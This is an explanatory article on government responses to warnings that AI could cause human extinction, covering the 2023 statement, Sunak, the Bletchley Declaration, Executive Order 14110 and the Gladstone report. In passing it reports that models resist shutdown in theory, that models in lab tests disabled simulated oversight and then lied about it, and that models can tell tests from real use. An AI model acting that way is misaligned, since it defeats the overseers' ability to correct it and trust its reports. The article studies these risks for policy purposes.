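# How governments have responded to warnings that AI could cause human extinction

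## What an extinction warning asks of a government

Since 2023, leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and the heads of several companies that build it have warned that the technology could end human life. In the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement from May 2023, they ranked the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Describing AI as a possible cause of human extinction is called the extinction-risk framing. Governments have had to decide whether to accept, soften or reject this framing, and their answers have varied between countries and, in some countries, from year to year.

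To heed an extinction warning, governments have to act on a harm that has never happened and that would leave nobody alive to learn from it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, calls the general difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. If officials act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

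### The argument in brief

The argument begins with AI companies' attempts to build systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such tasks. Some researchers expect progress toward superintelligence to speed up through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human help.

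A modern AI system can also learn goals its developers did not intend, because they train it on examples and reward it for good results rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A system whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions is "misaligned", and developers have no reliable way to check for this. They can test a system, but models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), human oversight also weakens once systems become too capable for people to notice or understand their bad behaviour.

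The last part of the warning concerns whether people could correct a misaligned system. Staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. A capable misaligned system would therefore have reason to resist shutdown and compete with people for resources, and people might lose. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes a version of this argument to 12 speakers. The boldest claim in that version is that most possible goals leave no place for humans.

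The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the case into six claims about the period to 2070: (1) building powerful, goal-directed AI becomes possible and affordable; (2) there are strong incentives to build it; (3) aligned systems are much harder to make than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned systems seek power over people; (5) the problem grows until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) sets out this argument and then disputes it. A government can accept the early claims, as any ministry with an AI investment plan more or less does, without accepting the later ones.

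One objection to extinction warnings is that people could switch a dangerous system off. The standard reply is that such a system would tend to avoid shutdown, and Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this reply a mathematical form in 2021. They modelled an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, with shutdown as a state that leads nowhere else. When they shuffled the rewards among the states, staying on was the better choice in at least as many versions as shutting down was, because staying on keeps more states within reach. Thorstad answers that counting shuffles reveals little about an agent that somebody has trained. Suppose a decent person could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Under most shuffles of that person's values, one of the crimes would rank highest, but this doesn't make the person's decency a matter of luck.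 An agent could also have a use for power without being willing to disempower humanity to get it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise concludes that the existing arguments about shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence.

These criticisms weaken the claim that catastrophe is the expected outcome, but they do less to show that future systems will accept correction. Thorstad points out that GPT-4o, asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, refused and gave sound moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a question is weak evidence of how an agent will act during a task. Bengio and colleagues review laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it.

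People could also cause a disaster by using AI to make weapons, even if no AI system is misaligned. The evidence for this risk is more concrete. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports a recent expert consensus that AI is lowering the expertise such misuse requires. How much this raises the actual danger is uncertain, since an attacker must still obtain materials and equipment and carry out difficult procedures. Governments are also more familiar with this kind of risk. They already have treaties and agencies for biological and chemical weapons, and they can extend these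 to AI without taking a view on whether machines will resist shutdown.

### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

Officials often accept one of three ideas, extinction, existential risk or catastrophic risk, while avoiding another. Extinction is the death of all humans. Existential risk is broader. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which would include a future in which people survive but never again direct their own affairs. Catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass death, that need not come anywhere near extinction. Laws define it with numerical thresholds. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that 2025 law on advanced AI sets the threshold at about 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. An event could do many times that much harm without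 threatening humanity's survival.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The term doesn't specify how much harm follows. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the definitions in use and sorted the scenarios by severity and by how hard they would be to stop. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the most severe consequences, such as human extinction. Official definitions fall at different points on this scale. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, whereas the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, on Stix and colleagues' reading, does not require the loss to be irreversible. *Reframing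 AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could also lose control through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it.

A legislature can therefore regulate loss of control as a serious malfunction without mentioning extinction. The EU does this by treating it as a "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models (models that can perform many kinds of task). The EU's code lists loss of control as one of four such risks. Bengio and colleagues instead use "systemic risk" to mean the effects of AI's spread through society, such as lost jobs.

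### Levels of recognition

How formally a state acknowledges a risk matters as much as which risk it acknowledges. Suppose people in Norvania, an invented country, worry that nobody will be able to shut down some future AI system. This worry could appear at six levels of formality.

| Level of recognition | How the worry reads in Norvania | What it commits the state to |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's remark | The prime minister tells an audience that AI "could wipe us out". | Nothing. A successor can drop the subject. |
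| Commissioned or advisory report | Professors whom the science ministry pays write that some experts find extinction plausible. | Nothing, unless the government adopts the findings. |
| Signed declaration | Norvania and twenty other states express concern about AI that escapes human control. | A political promise that no court will enforce. |
| Official risk assessment or register | The interior ministry lists "loss of control of an AI system" and scores its likelihood and impact. | An official judgement that can steer planning and budgets. |
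| Wording in a statute | The preamble to an AI act notes that advanced systems may resist shutdown. | Guidance for courts and agencies. Companies owe nothing yet. |
| Binding duty with penalties | Developers of the largest models must test for resistance to shutdown and report the results, or pay a fine. | Enforcement against those who disobey. |

The table runs from vivid language at the top to legal force at the bottom. A state need not go through the levels in order, so its parliament could impose the duty even if no leader had ever spoken of extinction. California's SB 53 is an example of the bottom row. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish their safety frameworks, and carries civil penalties, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Some official texts fall between levels. The European Commission's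 guidelines on the AI Act are not binding, according to its *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the Act, which is binding, on them.

Commissioned reports are the documents that readers most often mistake for a government's position. The British Crown owns the copyright to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British government institute helped to supply its secretariat, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. But according to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Bengio and colleagues write in the report that some experts consider human extinction a plausible result of losing control of AI. The British and Indian ministers who wrote its forewords mention neither extinction nor loss of control, and focus on growth, inclusion and cooperation.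 The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page about the report, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), presents it as information from independent experts that makes no specific policy recommendations. Ministries fund independent reports because independence makes the findings credible, but it also leaves ministries free to ignore them. The findings become a government's position only when someone with authority adopts them, for instance in a formal reply or a bill.

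### Frontier models, compute thresholds and safety institutes

Any rule about extreme risk has to specify which AI systems it covers. The usual target is the frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, applies the label in its database *Data on AI Models* to models that ranked in the top ten by training computation when they were released. That threshold changes as new models come out, but lawmakers generally prefer a fixed one.

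Some governments use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Eight billion people each doing one sum per second without rest would need about 40 million years to do that many. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, as did a United States executive order that has since been revoked. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2.1×10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 4.6×10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 (2025). The European Commission estimates that a training run at the EU threshold costs tens of millions of euros. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 quotes a statement that companies at the 10^26 level spend hundreds of millions of dollars on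 training.

Computation appeals to lawmakers because developers can count it and it tracks capability fairly well, but it is a crude measure of danger. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, so a fixed threshold would soon cover far more than the frontier models. It can also miss systems that matter. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in one design but perhaps only 10^24 in another that does more computation each time someone uses it. Neither the EU threshold nor the American one counted the computation done during use.

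The other common instrument is the AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Britain's has been called the AI Security Institute since 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe an exercise in which it gave two leading models tasks that a system would have to complete to copy itself onto new machines. The models did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently on the other tasks. Such tests inform a government, but an institute can stop a release only if the law gives it that power.

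### Why a government may decline the framing

Doubt about the evidence is the most respectable reason for a government to hesitate over an extinction warning. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last test. They rated the evidence overall as "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence and not an estimate of probability.

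Experts who read the same literature can disagree about what it shows. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible" because the evidence was, on balance, against it. The study with the soundest method found evidence against it, and the two studies that supported it could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised answers. In the same year, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading models were starting to show it reliably. Ministers can therefore cite expert work whether they are sceptical or worried. Both works also rely on models from 2025 or earlier, and Uuk and colleagues warned that such assessments may lag behind the systems they cover.

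Researchers also disagree about what a government should do with weak evidence. Their dispute is about who carries the burden of proof, so experiments will not settle it. Thorstad wants an argument as strong as the policy interest it has attracted. Uuk and colleagues reply, in effect, that governments should spend on better tests, and neither dismiss the risk nor react with short-term alarm, because losing control of AI could be irreversible while gaps in the evidence can be filled.

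Governments can also decline the extinction framing for reasons that have little to do with the science. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-style texts, each from a different camp. One warns of extinction. Another, by the investor Marc Andreessen, treats growth as the source of everything good and regulation as the enemy of progress. The third, from the Distributed AI Research Institute, focuses on communities that technology has harmed. Scholars in this camp point to surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias, and some argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. Three texts cannot show how much influence each camp has, but they do show that a minister can reject the extinction framing because it would lead to too much regulation or to regulation of the wrong things.

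Competition between states makes it harder for a government to act, even if it believes the warning. A country that restrains its own AI developers gives up economic growth and perhaps military strength, while everyone would benefit from avoiding extinction, including rivals that restrained nobody. If those rivals carry on, the restraint may not make anyone much safer. The same reasoning supports an international agreement, provided that each side can check what the others are doing.

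## The first official answers, 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by AI scientists and executives. They wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and put the danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed, as did professors from Chinese universities and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

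The signatories did not ask governments to do anything in particular. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted a sentence that experts could sign even if they disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies. He told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that a list of 30 proposals would have diluted the message (*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). The lack of specific requests also meant that a government could endorse the sentence without changing any policy.

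An open letter in March, organised by another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had gone further by calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk, but few people at the leading AI companies did. The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, did not say whether the administration would urge Congress to regulate AI, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. A reporter also read her one researcher's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". The Independent reported that she and several other people in the briefing room chuckled.

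### Doubts about the warning

Sceptics of the May statement told Roose that AI was still too immature to threaten humanity's existence, and that they worried more about biased and incorrect answers. In Britain, UKTN's *AI extinction warning* reported that some people in the AI community agreed with the statement and others thought it overblown.

Other critics questioned the signatories' motives. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Sara Goudarzi (2023) asked why companies that feared the technology so much kept releasing and improving it. She quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias.

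Some signatories may have had a commercial motive. Altman supported requiring makers of large models to hold a government licence, and a company as big as OpenAI could afford licensing more easily than a newcomer. But Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers, and university professors had little to gain from licensing. People can also give a true warning for selfish reasons, so the charge of self-interest is more relevant to who should write the rules than to whether the danger is real.

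### Sunak's replies

Britain had settled its approach to AI before the extinction statement appeared. In March 2023 ministers announced a "pro-innovation" policy, which Freddie Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, summarised as "keenly light touch". They were reluctant to create a new regulator or make rules for the industry legally binding, and planned instead to ask existing bodies, such as the Health and Safety Executive, to cover AI within their own fields. Some worried at the time that those bodies would lack the power to curb the dangers.

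Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the Center published its sentence. They reported discussing risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" in a joint statement, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The executives agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million of initial funding.

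When the extinction statement came out, Sunak told broadcasters that people would be concerned by the reports, but offered reassurance that the government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). Over the next two weeks, he and his advisers mostly talked about more familiar dangers. Matt Clifford, his taskforce adviser, warned that AI could help people make deadly weapons within two years (The Irish Times, *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, 2023). Sunak wanted to avoid "scaremongering", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023). At a technology conference in London, an interviewer asked him whether he believed there was an existential risk. He talked about jobs and misuse, then mentioned risks "that some would call existential" (The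 Independent, *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*). At the same event he proposed Britain as the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation" (UKTN, *Sunak wants UK to be 'geographical home of global AI safety'*, 2023), though his government still had no plans for an AI law of its own.

The 2023 *National Risk Register*, the British government's public assessment of emergencies the country might face, classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem rather than a sudden emergency. It gave increased disinformation and reduced economic competitiveness as examples of possible harm. The register scored acute risks, including a pandemic, for likelihood and impact, but it did not score AI.

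Sunak gave his fullest answer on 26 October, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he warned that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted the extinction sentence in full. He told listeners not to lose sleep over it and said some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very serious, however unlikely they were, and because many of the technology's biggest developers were giving the warning. On the same day the government published papers in which it could not rule out that AI would pose an "existential threat", according to City A.M.'s *Rishi Sunak*.

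Sunak still did not propose a law. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he chose to pay for better evidence and announced that Britain would set up the world's first AI safety institute. Until then only the developers had tested their models, and Sunak did not want them "marking their own homework". The institute would examine new models for everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all".

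The institute went beyond the March policy by expanding what the British state could find out, but it depended on the companies' goodwill. Sunak said the companies had trusted Britain with privileged access to their models, and he announced no legal power to demand that access or to act on a bad result. The government had responded to the extinction warning by setting up the institute, while keeping its light-touch policy in place.

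### Von der Leyen and the White House

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also quoted the whole sentence in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (2023), which she gave to the European Parliament on 13 September. She introduced it as an example of "very real threats" that Europeans should not underestimate. The speech contains none of the doubts about the warning that Sunak expressed six weeks later.

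Her main legislative answer, however, was older than the warning. She had promised a law on AI in her 2019 political programme, and the Commission had already proposed the AI Act. In September 2023 she asked Parliament and the member states to adopt it as soon as possible, and the warning may have helped her argue for speed. Her newer proposals included a global panel of experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), to study AI's benefits as well as its risks. Like Sunak, she also moved within minutes from human extinction to industrial policy, proposing to give AI start-ups access to Europe's supercomputers, which would help them build more AI.

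US President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May 2023. The White House then got seven major technology companies to agree to voluntary rules on safety, security and trust. Von der Leyen cited the agreement as an example of dialogue with developers. She wanted companies in Europe to follow the AI Act's principles voluntarily until the law took effect. In the United States, no such law was coming to replace the companies' promises if they lost interest.

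### The Security Council's first AI meeting

Britain, then president of the United Nations Security Council, convened the Council's first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that AI's creators had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he also backed calls for a new UN body to govern AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model.

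Two invited experts spoke next. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concentrated on misuse and unpredictable behaviour, and asked governments to develop ways of testing AI systems. He did not mention extinction, although the head of his company had signed the statement seven weeks earlier. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, giving a personal view, told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction". He argued that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding a solution might take decades.

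None of the Council's 15 members repeated the word, according to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). Mozambique came closest to proposing a policy. Its deputy foreign minister said that states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if "credible evidence" emerged that it posed an existential risk. He did not specify what evidence would count or who would judge it. Ecuador's delegate asked how people could ensure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us". He called for a binding international framework, but most of his specific demands concerned autonomous weapons.

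China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, came close to the concern about loss of control when he said he wanted countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people could always "press the pause button at critical moments". He also accused certain developed countries of obstructing other countries' technological progress. The American delegate listed disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses, but did not mention losing control of AI.

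Other governments doubted that the Council should be discussing the subject. Brazil's ambassador thought it was too early to see AI mainly as a security matter and preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. Russia's delegate expected experts to need years to establish what the risks were. He also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, so within two hours a permanent member of the Council had resisted Guterres's proposal. The meeting closed without a decision.

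### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the British summit opened. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can place duties on companies only where Congress has already given the president that power. The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers civil rights, jobs, privacy and consumer protection as well as safety. Its reporting duties are the part that bears on extreme risks, and they work in four steps.

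The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large model, trained on broad data and useful in many settings, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

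Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. He told the secretary of commerce to use the Act within 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing these models or intended to. The stated purpose was to ensure a continuous supply of "safe, reliable, and effective AI".

The order required the companies to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and explain how they protected both from theft and sabotage. They also had to report results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and "self-replication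 or propagation".

There was no agreed way to measure whether a model met the definition, so the last step was to set temporary thresholds based on computation. The Commerce Department could replace them later.

| What the company had | Threshold | What it had to report |
|---|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Training plans, security measures, ownership of the weights, red-team results |
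| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with very fast internal connections | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Its existence, location and total computing power |

The general threshold was about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so it targeted the next generation of models. A cluster at the third threshold could do 10^26 operations in less than 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, which suggests officials considered biological weapons a nearer danger than the others. Under a separate emergency power, Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models that could help with cyberattacks.

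Between them, the order's statement of purpose, its definitions and these reporting rules mention evasion of human control and self-replication, which is one way a system might escape its operators. They do not mention extinction. Within five months of the extinction warning, a binding American text therefore covered two of the central worries behind it, as matters of national security. The duties were modest. Before the government issued its guidance, a company had to report the tests it had run, but the reporting rules did not require it to run any or let officials block a release. The order also depended on the president's support. Biden's successor rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the date recorded on NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

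### The Bletchley Declaration

Sunak's summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to a joint declaration. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Ukraine, but not Russia. Sunak had defended inviting China, arguing that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers.

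The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with AI's benefits and its everyday risks, such as unfairness and loss of privacy. Later, in a passage on frontier models, the countries recognise "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They do not define "catastrophic" or give a number of deaths. Deliberate harm would come from people misusing AI, while unintentional harm could come from "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning misaligned AI. The countries were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also mention disinformation as a risk that frontier systems may amplify.

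The declaration contains neither "extinction" nor "existential", and the countries do not explain the omission. The most likely reason is that every country had to accept every sentence. Sunak had said beforehand that governments lacked a shared understanding of the risks, and the Security Council debate in July had shown how far apart they were. Governments worried about engineered viruses and governments worried about uncontrollable machines could both agree to "catastrophic", as could those that thought uncontrollable machines were fiction. Even the host had called losing control of AI very unlikely. Some newspapers made the text sound stronger than it was. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), for example, reported that the countries had agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity", a phrase that the declaration does not contain.

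The countries promised each other little, and none of their promises required them to pass a law. They resolved to identify risks of shared concern, build a scientific understanding of them, support a network of safety research and meet again in 2024. Each country would develop its own policies, which could differ "based on national circumstances". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, including once in the promise to act on frontier risks. The countries said developers of the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. They also agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, language Britain had used in its March policy.

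Still, China and the United States had agreed in writing that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and that the harm might be unintended. Neither had said as much in the Security Council in July. Outside government, four of Britain's national academies asked for more balance. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) called for systems to deal with AI's immediate effects on people's lives as well as "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk".

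The summit's most lasting results were institutions. The United States announced there that it would create its own AI safety institute, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). Sunak had also promised to propose that the attending countries nominate an expert panel, inspired by the IPCC, to publish a report on the state of AI science. That idea led to the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio, who had signed the May statement.

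## The United States executive branch in 2024

In 2024 two federal departments received studies that covered, among other topics, whether AI could cause human extinction. The State Department's contractor urged emergency measures. The Department of Homeland Security's contractor found no compelling evidence that AI could take over from humanity within 30 years. Neither study stated government policy. Agencies also carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order, mostly by preparing for possible misuse of AI.

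### The Gladstone report

In October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and the extinction statement of May 2023, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation invited bids for a study of AI. The bureau, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, won the $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Its founders included the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had been briefing the government since 2021. They told TIME that many officials at the early briefings agreed the risks were significant but said another department was responsible for them.

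The brothers and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, delivered their report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), in February 2024, and Gladstone released it publicly on 11 March. The report drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, security experts, and staff of cloud computing companies and the leading AI developers. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that they had also sought out sceptics and asked weapons experts from several agencies to look for flaws in the analysis and recommendations.

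The report became famous for its warning that advanced AI could, in the worst case, "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". News outlets put "extinction-level" in their headlines. But the executive summary does not contain the phrase, and its argument mentions extinction only in a footnote, which defines catastrophic risks as going "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction". Most of the summary is about national security and weapons of mass destruction, which the bureau already handled.

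Harris and colleagues divided the danger into two categories. "Weaponisation" covers people using AI to do harm, for example by designing a biological weapon, running a huge disinformation campaign or directing a swarm of armed drones. In one of their examples, somebody types a one-line command to crash the North American electric grid, and the system carries it out. Loss of control covers a future system that escapes "all human efforts to contain its impact". According to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, they used the argument from instrumental convergence to reason that a misaligned system would be dangerous simply because it was so good at pursuing goals. Their summary cites Alexander Turner and colleagues' mathematical work on the argument.

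They thought competition made both dangers worse. The first company to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything might collect most of the profits, so each company had an immediate reason to move fast and a much weaker reason to spend money on safety.

### What Gladstone proposed

The plan had two stages, in case AI advanced faster than Congress could legislate. In the first one to three years, the executive branch would impose interim safeguards under existing laws. It would set up an "AI Observatory" to track the technology, require developers to follow safety and security rules, and create a task force to oversee them. It would also tighten controls on the supply of advanced chips. According to TIME, the plan also called for the government to explore licensing chip exports only if the chips could reveal whether they were being used for a very large training run. This would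 help enforce a proposed ban on training models larger than GPT-4.

In the second stage, Congress would create a new agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to write rules and issue licences. Congress would also make developers liable for harm, with criminal penalties for the worst violations. The plan also covered training for officials, public money for safety research, and an international agency to check that countries were complying.

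**Licensing** would depend on the amount of computation used in training. A company would need permission to train or release a model above one threshold, and training a model above a higher threshold would be illegal. The agency could raise the thresholds as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower them if existing models turned out to be more dangerous than expected. Harris and colleagues suggested choosing the thresholds by working backwards from a "breakout timeline", the time somebody starting from nothing would need to match the best current system. In their example, they aimed for 18 months to match GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions, to give governments time to react.

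The resulting thresholds were very strict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the full report and sympathised with its aims, listed them in *On the Gladstone Report*. A second tier of models began at 10^23 operations, a third at 10^24, and a fourth, considered too risky to develop at all for the time being, at 10^25. Biden's order required only reports, starting at 10^26. TIME described the ban as starting just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, but by Epoch AI's estimate GPT-4 had used about twice the limit. One of the report's authors replied to Mowshowitz that the numbers only illustrated the method and were not recommendations. Mowshowitz answered that people would treat them as a proposal anyway, and he thought 10^27 was the lowest realistic threshold for a ban.

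The emergency powers would let the government suspend a company's licence, order it to halt particular capabilities, or, at the extreme, impose a general moratorium on AI development. Companies could sue for their losses if the order later proved unjustified. Mowshowitz disliked the label but wanted the government to have something like these powers.

The report also proposed **limits on publishing model weights**. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and modify it, and the report noted how cheaply users could remove its safety features. It urged the government to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders. Edouard Harris called this an "extremely challenging recommendation to make", because open models had done a great deal of good. But publication is irreversible, and if a published model later proves dangerous, he told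 TIME, "all you can do is just take the damage". The report also raised the possibility of blocking research that makes training more efficient, which lets people build powerful models with fewer chips, but conceded that this might be unworkable.

### How officials and critics responded

The first page of the report carries a disclaimer that its contents do not reflect the views of the State Department or the United States government. *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, by Egan, reports that a State Department official repeated this to CNN and confirmed that the department had commissioned the work as part of its continuing assessment of AI. A White House spokesperson, Robyn Patterson, praised Biden's executive order and said the president would keep urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. In the remarks CNN quoted, she did not address extinction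 or any of Gladstone's proposals. The department did not tell TIME whether its bureau had decided to monitor AI, the decision the study was meant to inform.

Critics focused on the report's evidence. Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, pointed out that by the report's own account there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future system would behave dangerously. There was none that it would behave safely either, and the report relied on theory and on experiments with weaker models. The report also included estimates from experts at leading AI companies, who put the chance that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. These estimates were described in the report as informal and probably biased, and Edouard Harris later wrote that he and his colleagues had put the question to only "5-10" people.

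The question was also badly framed. Mowshowitz noted that an AI campaign that swung a presidential election might count as a global and irreversible effect. The estimates are therefore weak evidence about extinction, and nobody could have established at the end of the year whether they had been right. He also objected that the report quoted alarming remarks from a few insiders, who might have been the most worried of the 200 interviewed, instead of giving the share of people asked who thought their own company was unprepared. He accepted most of the report's conclusions but did not think it should persuade an informed sceptic.

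The study cost a quarter of a million dollars, which is not much for a federal study. The plan's potential cost to industry mattered more. Mowshowitz thought the example thresholds would gravely harm American competitiveness and push development abroad, mostly to friendly countries. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told TIME that a ban on publishing weights might simply send open-source developers to Europe. Other critics questioned the report's priorities. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that the report contained "a lot of hype" but also real threats. He liked the proposals for securing the supply chain but wanted more attention to bias, deepfakes and disinformation.

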